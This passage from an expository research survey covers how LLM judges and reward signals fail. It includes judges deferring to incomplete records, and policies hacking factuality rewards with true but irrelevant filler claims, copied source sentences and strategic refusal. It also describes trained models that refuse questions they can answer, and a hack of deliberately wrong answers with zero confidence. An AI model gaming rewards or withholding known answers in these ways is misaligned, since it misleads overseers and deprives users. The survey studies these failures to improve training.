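| An older document that a newer one updated but didn't replace | After the update | Yes |

Testing judges on correct answers as well shows which ones take shortcuts. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B objected to 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but also to 43 of the 48 citations that were right on the date in question, so it was mostly objecting to old documents. The four judges in the main study accepted nearly all of the correct citations.

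Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, with any sentences mentioning the replacement removed. Some prompts added a line from a record of which documents were in force. With a correct record, every judge caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup in the record would have caught all of them. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught, counting only verdicts that gave the replacement as the reason.

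| Judge | Texts only | Record line: "in force" | Record line: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and a second random set of deletions gave the same result. This happened even though the record's statement "no replacement recorded" was true.

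The judges didn't comment on most of the missed citations. When the researchers later let judges report conflicts between the record and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 documents, so it had apparently detected many conflicts that it hadn't mentioned before. The other judges used this option three times at most.

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. Given the record without the warning, GPT-5.5 and Gemini never objected to a document that had only been updated. With the warning, they objected to 8 and 6 of the 48 such documents, the same numbers as when they had only the texts. The record was right about all of these documents. The judges therefore seem to have stopped relying on the record and gone back to the texts, rather than weighing the two in each case.

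These judges deferred to a faulty record, while many of those given swapped reference answers resisted, perhaps because these judges had weaker prior beliefs. In the pilot, Gemini saw only the citation for 24 outdated answers and identified the replacement for 11, so it apparently didn't know many of them from training. The texts also offered only indirect clues, such as similar titles. Even without a record, Gemma caught only 2 of 15 replacements when the two documents had different titles, while GPT-5.5 caught 13.

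Shah and colleagues also point out that trusting the record was defensible, since nothing in the prompt suggested it had gaps. They tested only one collection, in which new documents often repeat the old title and much of the abstract. Judges may find it harder to spot replacements among contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the original.

### When a reference answer helps

Judges can also rely too much on a reference that is entirely correct. In the summary-grading test described earlier, a judge that had the article flagged true sentences because the reference summary left them out. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also gave the judge the reference summary without the article. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 632 sentences, about half of which contained errors.

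| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The gap between 0.565 and 0.552 is too small to show that the reference did harm on its own, but it clearly didn't help. With both texts available, the judge behaved more as if it had only the reference. One untested explanation in the paper is that comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article for support.

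On short factual questions, the same judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 with a supporting passage and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is that correct answers that repeat it are easy to accept. But the judge also caught more wrong answers with the reference answer (88%) than with the passage (85%).

Legal grading shows the same contrast within a single benchmark. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to questions on Chinese law, and people checked which answer in each pair was better. Five judges chose between the answers with and without a reference. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

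| Judge | All tasks, no reference | All tasks, with reference | Legal writing, no reference | Legal writing, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 88.7 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 86.1 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.7 | 83.4 | 71.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 65.3 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the overall gains to the fact that legal questions often have a definite answer in a statute or precedent. On tasks such as predicting a sentence or the outcome of a case, the reference raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78.9% to 93.9%. A defence pleading, by contrast, can be good in many ways. Only 124 pairs involved writing, so the two declines in the last column amount to fewer than seven pairs each. Two smaller Qwen models, tested separately, also improved overall but did slightly worse on writing.

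The overall gains may overstate how much references help in practice. Annotators used the same reference answers to write the criteria for choosing the better answer, so a judge given the reference was also given much of the marking scheme.

### What the judge takes the added text to be

Irrelevant explanations did little harm in the safety experiments, but irrelevant source documents led to more false accusations in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. When the judge checked an answer against passages meant for a different question, it made 20.9 false accusations per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones. A likely reason is that a definition of a word that isn't in the request has no obvious use, while a wrong source looks like the document the answer should agree with, so true statements appear unsupported.

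Showing a judge the question can also change how it grades. With no supporting passage, the judge flagged 54% of correct short answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. The paper suggests that the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and use it as a reference, but the two prompts also differed in wording.

Added text therefore seems to improve verdicts most when the judge has no firm belief about the disputed point and the text settles it. The judge also needs instructions for using the text. A developer who supplies a reference summary, for example, could tell the judge that a claim missing from the summary can still be true. None of these experiments tested that instruction.

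Evidence from AI agents is also mixed. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which covers 3,808 tasks involving software tools, found that giving judges the correct result sometimes made them less reliable, while structured grading criteria improved their performance by up to 6.5 percentage points.

### Training a reward model to use its documents

ContextualJudgeBench, a 2025 benchmark from Salesforce, tests whether judges can choose the better of two answers using a supplied document. Its 2,000 pairs cover refusal, faithfulness to the document, completeness and conciseness. The criteria apply in order, so completeness matters only if both answers are equally faithful. OpenAI's o1 did best in the original tests, at about 55%. A pair counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer with the answers in both orders, so guessing would score 25%, not 50%.

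*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores on part of the benchmark, counting each pair once, so guessing would score 50%. Open models without special training scored 54–62%, and three specialist graders scored 46–61%. When the right choice was to admit that the document lacked the answer, one of these graders, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, preferred that response only 2% of the time.

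The researchers then trained several models on pairs from ContextualJudgeBench and on new pairs about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. In some of the legal examples, they removed the passage that answered the question, and the preferred response was to say that the evidence was insufficient. This rule deliberately ranks abstaining above answering from memory, even when the answer is true.

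Ministral-8B had the best result on ContextualJudgeBench, rising from 56.8% to 72.7%. Its preference for justified abstentions rose from 30% to 78%, but its score on completeness in question answering rose only from 28% to 50%, no better than guessing. The tests covered models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they don't show how current frontier models would score.

At first, training on the legal pairs alone raised Ministral's accuracy on the researchers' own legal benchmark only from 59.3% to 61.9%. Abstentions in these pairs averaged about 11 tokens (short chunks of text) and attempted answers roughly 100, so a model could learn to prefer one length without checking the evidence. After the researchers rewrote the pairs to make the lengths more similar and added the ContextualJudgeBench pairs, accuracy reached 84.9%. The test pairs had gone through similar rewriting, so part of that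 gain may come from learning the style of the rewrites.

A test using yes-or-no questions about US housing law, each supplied with the relevant statute, avoids that problem. Before training, Ministral preferred "yes" almost every time, so it was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was yes and 0.3% of those whose answer was no. After training, it was right on 61% of the "yes" questions and 74% of the "no" questions. Its scores now depended on the statute, which had barely affected them before, but it still chose the wrong answer about a third of the time.

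## Reward hacking when factual accuracy is itself the reward

Developers can have software check an answer's claims against outside evidence and reward the policy for the claims that pass, instead of learning a reward from human choices. A false statement then can't earn a high score just because raters like it. The policy can still hack this reward, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

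### From an answer to a score

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore, an automatic fact-checking procedure, as the basis of a reward for long answers. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a search engine retrieves evidence about each one, and the language model labels whether the evidence supports the claim. The answer's precision is the share of its claims that are supported. The researchers cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds so they could use the procedure during training.

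Precision can favour an answer that contains very little information. For example, a user might ask about a scientist's life. One answer correctly gives her nationality, profession and century of birth, and nothing else, so its precision is 100%. Another makes nine true claims about her career but gets the date of a prize wrong, so its precision is only 90%, even though it is much more informative.

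The reward that Chen and colleagues designed has three terms:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu w.$$

$T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number that are supported. The first term is close to precision, but the extra 1 in the denominator lowers the scores of very short answers. In the example, the short answer now gets 0.75 and the long one 0.82. The middle term rewards detail. In the last term, $w$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the reward depends on detail and on the judge's preference.

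### True claims that don't answer the question

The reward includes a judge's preference to keep answers relevant. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a policy in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail but contained almost nothing about him.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

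| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers less than half the time. The answers contained more supported claims than before, some barely related to the question, rather than shrinking to a few safe claims as in the scientist example. Adding a reward for detail raised precision further, because the policy added general statements that were easy to get right. If an answer makes six specific claims about a person and three are true, its precision is 50%. Adding six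 well-known facts about the person's profession would raise it to 75%.

When the relevance term was added to precision, the win rate rose to 54.4% and precision was only 1.6 points lower. The hacking returned when the researchers increased the weight on detail tenfold. Answers then contained 88% more supported claims than the original model's, but the win rate fell to 45.7%. Nobody checked the answers by hand, so these win rates depend on GPT-4o's judgment of answer quality.

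Other ways of counting claims create different incentives. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives 1 point for each true claim and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim, true or false. If the penalty were 0.3, adding a claim would raise the expected reward whenever the claim was more than 30% likely to be true. This discourages unlikely guesses, but an easy, irrelevant true claim still adds 0.7. A stricter reward, used as a baseline in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, an answer with three claims passes 86% of the time and one with ten claims only 60%, which favours answers with fewer claims.

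*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) checked the facts in a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 1, but supported facts in the reasoning could earn back some or all of the lost point. False claims in the reasoning carried no penalty, so a model with a wrong answer could recover the full point by including 15 supported facts, however many false claims it also made.

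### Five factuality methods on a common test

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published training methods. They call Chen and colleagues' method FactGRPO. The original papers used different models, questions and measures, so the researchers first reproduced each method in a setting close to the original.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
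|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography score, gain over ordinary preference training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against the model with ordinary preference training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Combined score for precision and detail | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
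| FAITH | Average precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

KnowRL's gain seems real, but its accuracy score excludes questions the model declines to answer. On 500 short factual questions, refusals rose from 10% to 93% and correct answers fell from nine to two.

The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with all five methods. None significantly improved its accuracy on short questions, and on a test of common misconceptions, FAITH lowered accuracy by about 25 points and FactGRPO by about 18. Only two gains on long answers were significant, both on biographies and both after the researchers excluded irrelevant claims. One was in FAITH's precision, but its biographies had shrunk from 274 words to about three and contained an average of 0.4 supported claims. The other was in FactGRPO's combined score for precision and detail, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342. That gain was no longer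 significant when the researchers slightly raised the number of claims required for a complete answer.

Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler" for claims that are true but don't address the prompt. When prompted for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one FactGRPO model produced a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by an explanation of what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. Because the relevance term adds at most 0.1, a relevant answer that scored 0.7 on the first term would still have received a lower total reward.

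About two-fifths of the long answers contained filler, except those from FAITH, and FactGRPO's reward rose with the amount of filler. But training didn't clearly make the problem worse, since the untrained model averaged 1.4 filler claims per biography and the FactGRPO model averaged 1.1. The experiment therefore shows that filler earns a higher reward, but the falling win rates in the original paper are better evidence that a policy learns to exploit this.

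To find out what each reward favoured, the researchers scored every method's answers with every method's reward. On FLAME's reward, answers from the model trained with FLAME scored lower than the untrained model's, at 1.04 points per thousand words compared with 1.13, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers had to use substitutes for FLAME's reward models because its developers hadn't released them.

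FactGRPO's reward favoured its own model only because the other models' answers lacked the required format and automatically scored −1. FAITH's reward model accepts an answer that is only part of the correct one, so a single word can pass. Its training examples were also very short, which is probably the main reason its biographies got shorter. Amatya and colleagues conclude that these rewards credit length, format or brevity instead of the factuality that the benchmarks measure.

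The researchers confirmed little of the published improvement, but some of their tests were too limited to rule it out. They trained FactGRPO for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained each method only once. One of the firmer results is that FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model on 190 prompts. The researchers couldn't reproduce that gain by retraining, perhaps because they left out the general-purpose data that the original developers had mixed in.

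### Copying the sources

Many assistants answer from documents retrieved by a search. Developers can reward these assistants for faithfulness, the share of an answer's sentences that the documents support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that policies raise this share by copying from the documents.

They count a sentence as copied if at least half its words belong to exact matches of five or more words with the documents. Otherwise, they call it authored. Let ρ be the share of sentences that are copied, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of copied and authored sentences that a checking model accepts. The reward is then

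$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, the checker accepted about 96% of the sentences that the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 copied and 85% of those it wrote itself. Increasing the copied share from 20% to 80% would therefore raise the reward from 0.87 to 0.94, even if the model's own sentences became no more reliable.

The researchers trained this model with GRPO, a widely used method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also tried two common defences, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying. All values in the table except length are percentages.

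| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Questions refused | Correct short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO, drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO, copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Without a defence against reward hacking, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers shrank to 14 words and included the correct facts much less often. The policy had learned to quote a little and leave out much of what the user had asked for. Copying isn't always bad, since a quotation is as reliable as its source and some users want one.

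With the drift penalty, copying stayed near its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the copying penalty, the policy refused most questions. Many of its sentences, such as "The song was released" for a question about a song, also said so little that the checker accepted them based on the question alone.

A stronger drift penalty wouldn't solve this. In the idealised formula for the trained policy, it reduces the hacking and the intended improvement together.

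GRPO adds to the problem by giving every sentence the same credit as the whole answer. In samples from untrained models, it would have reinforced 72% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, compared with 75.5% of the supported sentences that the models wrote themselves and that added information beyond the question.

Pham and colleagues reward individual sentences. A sentence gets credit only if the policy wrote it, the documents support it and the question alone does not. The method compares each sentence's credit with that of every other sentence sampled for the same question. The researchers tested four models on five sets of questions. At the median, the error rate of sentences the policy wrote fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human reviewers found 24.8% of one model's sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before.

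This reward also has gaps. It counts a close paraphrase as authored, although the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than before in most settings. It gives no reward for refusing, so the policy refuses less often when the documents don't contain the answer.

### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

If a correct answer earns +1 and any other response earns −1, then "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A guess with any chance of being right pays better. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, give abstentions 0 instead. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, so it pays when the policy is more than 50% confident. If a mistake costs λ points instead of 1, answering pays when

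$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A penalty of 4 raises the threshold to 80%. As *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes, a fixed penalty builds a fixed threshold into the model, and one earlier project trained a separate model for each penalty.

Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The results are percentages of the test questions.

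| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| +1 or −1 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| +1, 0 or −1 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued reward halved the rate of wrong answers and lowered the rate of correct ones by 3.7 points. Averaged over four benchmarks, it lowered the rate of correct answers by 7.8 points and the rate of wrong ones by 28.9 points. On hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model abstained 84.5% of the time and answered the rest incorrectly.

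The researchers also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which move the threshold to 25% and 75%. The abstention rate changed as expected, to 15.4% and 33.7%. Wei and colleagues prefer 0 because it gave the highest truthfulness score, which they define as the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. But training with a reward of 0 maximises that same score. The right value depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

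Several later methods adjust the abstention reward to how often the policy gets each question right. In *TIAR* (2026), Pan, Zhao and colleagues derive an abstention reward of $1-2p$, where $p$ is the policy's probability of answering correctly. The expected reward for answering is $2p-1$, so the threshold stays at 50%, but the policy has a stronger incentive to abstain below it and to answer above it. This reward did better than the fixed one on 17 of 31 datasets in a single training run, which is only weak evidence of an improvement. *CalibraRL* (2026) and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) use related adjustments for models that look up documents.

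### When refusing takes over

The threshold describes what an ideal policy would do. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show that training can instead teach a model to refuse questions it can answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard questions and tracked 500 questions it usually got right. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would try to answer these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

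The hard questions caused the collapse. Because the model usually got them wrong, answering every question lost points on average, and training lowered its general tendency to answer. Once it almost never answered, there were almost no correct answers left to reinforce. The penalty for drifting from the original model also became too weak to pull it back. When the researchers removed the reward signal only from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

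Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapsing into abstention partly because answering everything may not have lost points on its training questions. That can't be the whole explanation. Without retrieved documents, one of the models in *TruthRL* gave more wrong answers (48.1%) than correct ones (30.6%) on CRAG before training, yet it still answered 24.9% correctly afterward. A penalty of 1 isn't reliably safe either, since *KARL* (2026) reports that the same three-valued reward drove models into early and irreversible abstention.

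The reproduction of KnowRL also shows how much refusal rates depend on training details. The version that Amatya and colleagues tested gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal, so refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when confidence is below 67%. Four of their runs ended with refusal rates of 97–100%. The refusal rate stayed near 0.2% in another run, which used a lower learning rate and some preliminary training on examples.

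GRPO can also change the threshold a developer chose. It divides the rewards in each group by their spread, so when only one response in a group attempts an answer, a penalty of 4 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues show that the threshold then moves to 50%.

To address this, the researchers make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence $c$. Developers apply the threshold only after training. The report earns $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so honest confidence scores best for a given answer. Used alone, this score allows a new hack. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% averages 0.79, but one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% gets 1. The researchers therefore add 2 points for a correct answer, which raises the honest model's average to 1.39 and leaves the deliberately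 wrong model's at 1.

With this combined reward, the small model answered about 80% of questions at the chosen threshold, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read its confidence from its internal state, so they didn't test whether it could report its confidence in words.

### What evidence checks repair

An evidence check removes most of the advantage that a falsehood gains when raters believe it or like how it sounds. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. Among the claims on which both people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted. The evidence also comes from outside the grader's weights, so in the earlier example of an agency with a new head, a search that found the announcement could correct the score without new human comparisons.

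VeriScore was right about only 65% of the claims it rejected. If a search finds no evidence for a true claim, VeriScore counts it as unsupported, so the reward favors facts that are easy to find online. When the researchers replaced web search with the Wikipedia article about each person, precision fell by about 20 points for methods that produced long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

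An evidence check doesn't establish whether a claim was worth making or whether the answer left out something important. Filler and copied sentences can pass every check, and a refusal may contain no claim to check. Developers can define copying and refusal fairly precisely, but assessing relevance usually requires a judge's opinion of the whole answer. This reintroduces a preference score, which may favour features such as lists or vague wording. Giving the score more weight to discourage filler also gives those biases more influence over what the policy learns.

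## What a trained model takes from its grader's factual mistakes

A developer with neither an answer key nor evidence to search can have an LLM judge estimate whether each answer is correct and use that estimate as the reward. Any judge will make some mistakes, and the policy may learn them. A mistake does little damage if it affects only the question the judge got wrong, but much more if it changes how the policy answers other questions.

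Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, compared graders in 814 training runs to see which of their mistakes spread to the policy. Mistakes about single answers hardly spread. But when a grader rejected a few correct answers of the same kind, the policy stopped answering nearly all questions of that kind, including ones it had always got right.

### The reward and the threshold

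The policies were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. This is TruthRL's three-valued reward on a different scale, so the break-even point for answering is again 50%. Each run trained on 750 questions from one dataset, with a penalty for drifting from the untrained model. The researchers then tested the policy on about 750 other questions and scored its responses against the true answers.

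One grader was an ordinary answer key. Five were open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which saw only the question and the answer and returned a probability that the answer was correct. The other two were Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, and one of the same small models with the reference answer added to its prompt.

A developer must set a threshold for accepting an answer to turn a judge's probability into a reward. At a threshold of 0.5, a judge built on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and policies trained with it learned to answer almost everything. Instructing the judge to output yes only when certain made little difference, so Yue and Vance raised the threshold until each judge accepted 50% or 35% of the answers. For Llama, they also tried a milder setting at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer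 key did.

A strict threshold makes some mistakes unavoidable. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share $A$ of all answers, then it must reject at least

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{A}{\rho}\right)$$

of the right ones, however much it knows. On PopQA, about 83% of Llama's answers to the training questions were right, and the Qwen judge accepted 37% of all answers at its strictest setting. It therefore had to reject at least 55% of the right answers.

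A judge can rate an answer as very likely correct and still give it no reward. The Qwen judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold for a reward was about 0.98. The policy therefore received 0, the same reward as for an answer the judge rated as certainly false. When Yue and Vance directly asked the Qwen judge trivia questions on which it had rejected a policy's correct answer, it answered 67–81% of them correctly.

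### Verdicts on single answers

A lenient grader rewards some wrong answers, and the policy memorises them. To test whether this affects other questions, the researchers built a grader that accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, so its mistakes followed no pattern that the policy could apply to new questions. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had learned which ones the grader accepted. On new questions, it accepted 35–36%, as expected by chance.

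Real judges gave a similar result. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points.

Correct verdicts didn't generalize much either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a baseline built from the untrained one. For each question, they sampled 32 answers from the untrained policy and took the most common one. The baseline abstained on the questions where the samples agreed least, and it abstained as often as the trained policy did. On a scale of 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Policies trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 1.0 point above it, but both of these gains could be due to chance.

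Training with these three graders corrected 1.5 to 2.0 answers per hundred new questions and made 1.1 to 1.5 right answers wrong. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since policies rewarded only for matching their own most common answers also changed in both directions. After subtracting those changes, the benefit from the grader's knowledge is 0.4 to 1.2 answers per hundred.

A reward can only reinforce answers the policy already produces. Learning that an answer about one film's director is right doesn't teach the policy who directed another film. On a new question, the policy can rely only on its own confidence, and training mostly taught it to act on that confidence in one attempt instead of 32.

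Preferences about the form of an answer did spread to new questions, because a policy can use the same form for any question. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. With one judge, Llama began writing full sentences, and about a third of its previously wrong answers were then marked correct, although the final check was lenient on a few of them.

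The finding that policies keep their existing knowledge depends on the drift penalty. Without it, 22–94% of answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by about half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge.

### How twelve answers cost a category

PopQA's 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, and Llama answered 12 of these correctly. At its strictest setting, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12.

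Yue and Vance then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones that had not appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. Afterwards, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 former states and 1% of the present-day ones. It had answered "Rome" for the Roman Empire in all 32 samples, but it refused the question after each of the six training runs. It still named Astana as the capital of Kazakhstan.

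The next table shows how this loss depends on the grader. All figures are for Llama, and every column except the last is for new PopQA questions. The reward is recalculated from the true answers, with "I don't know" worth 50.

| Grader | Reward | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) | Known former capitals refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 83.7 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| Sonnet | 84.2 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
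| Qwen judge with the reference | 85.9 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5 | 81.7 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen judge, accepts as many as the key | 81.0 | 6 | 26 | 42 |
| Qwen judge, accepts 50% | 74.3 | 2 | 48 | 88 |
| Qwen judge, accepts 35% | 69.0 | under 1 | 61 | 98 |

Strictness explains part of the loss. When the researchers added random rejections to the answer key until Llama abstained about as often as it did with the strict judges, Llama refused 50% of the former capitals. The rest came from which answers the judge rejected. The other three judges tested this way had similar effects. Llama refused 89–94% of the former capitals, and Qwen refused 53–64%.

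To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only its verdicts on the 12 correct answers.

| Correct former capitals rejected in training | Llama's refusals of new ones (%) | Qwen's refusals of new ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31 | 15 |
| 4 of 12 | 85 | 41 |
| 8 of 12 | 91 | 81 |
| 12 of 12 | 97 | 76 |

Refusals of present-day capitals stayed between 1% and 6%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the two Llama runs with no rejections differed widely (9% and 54%). The researchers repeated the test with a grader that accepted as many answers as the key. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them, although it abstained on only 6–8% of ordinary test questions.

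Four rejections might be enough because Llama answered only 12 of the 17 training questions about former states correctly. If the grader rejects four of those answers, about 8 of 17 (47%) earn a point, and "I don't know" earns a slightly higher reward on average. This can't be the full explanation, because Yue and Vance found that a rule based on expected reward didn't account for the differences between judges.

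As with reward tilt, training widened a difference in the grader's verdicts. One judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama policy trained with that judge refused 89% of the time on former states and 5% of the time on present-day ones, which is close to a rule of refusing only on former states.

Showing the judge the correct answer prevented the loss only at the judge's ordinary threshold for accepting answers. When Yue and Vance made the judge that saw the correct answer accept just 35% of answers, Llama refused to answer nearly three-quarters of the questions about former capitals that it had previously answered correctly. Rejecting answers at random would have caused much of this refusal, but not all of it.

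The refusals may extend beyond questions about former states. In an earlier test, Llama refused 80% of questions about capitals it knew, mostly those of obscure present-day places, compared with 63% after equally strict random rejections. The researchers also noticed that the judges often rejected correct answers to questions asking what country a place is in. Policies trained with the strict judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples, compared with 42% after training with random rejections and 3% with the answer key.

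### Knowledge that the policy withholds

A policy that says "I don't know" may have forgotten the answer or learned not to give it. To find out which, Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" and similar refusals, which forced the policy to give its best answer. Llama then correctly named 94% of the former capitals it had refused to name. It usually gave the same answer as before training, though for the Ottoman Empire four of the six runs produced Edirne, an earlier capital, instead of Constantinople.

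This policy's weights still stored the capital of the Roman Empire, but someone who tested the policy in the ordinary way would conclude that they didn't.

Strict training destroyed a little knowledge. When forced to answer, policies trained with the strict Qwen judge were 1.8 percentage points less accurate across all new questions than the untrained ones. The damage was much worse in four Qwen runs that ended with the policy refusing everything, where forced-answer accuracy fell from 26% before training to 4%.

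Those four runs used an answer key rather than a judge. On NQ-open, the key compares answers with short reference strings, and it rejected 37–39% of correct answers. These mistakes occurred across all kinds of questions, so the policies learned to refuse questions in general rather than only those in one category.

### Why averages and panels miss the loss

A developer who monitors accuracy and abstention would probably not notice that a model had stopped answering one category of question. Across the three datasets, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 of every hundred new questions despite knowing the answers, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same overall abstention rate. Strict judging hadn't increased refusals overall but had concentrated them on certain kinds of question.

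The milder setting's results are the most misleading. Compared with the 0.5 threshold, it cut Llama's wrong answers from 18% to 6% and barely lowered the reward, but Llama also refused to answer about an average of 42% of the former capitals it knew. That share ranged from 10% to 68% across runs.

Using several judges didn't help, because they tended to reject the same correct answers. When one strict judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge. But at the same strictness, it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the policies trained with it refused 85–95% of the former capitals. A more lenient panel rejected only two to four of the 12, but the researchers didn't train a policy with it.

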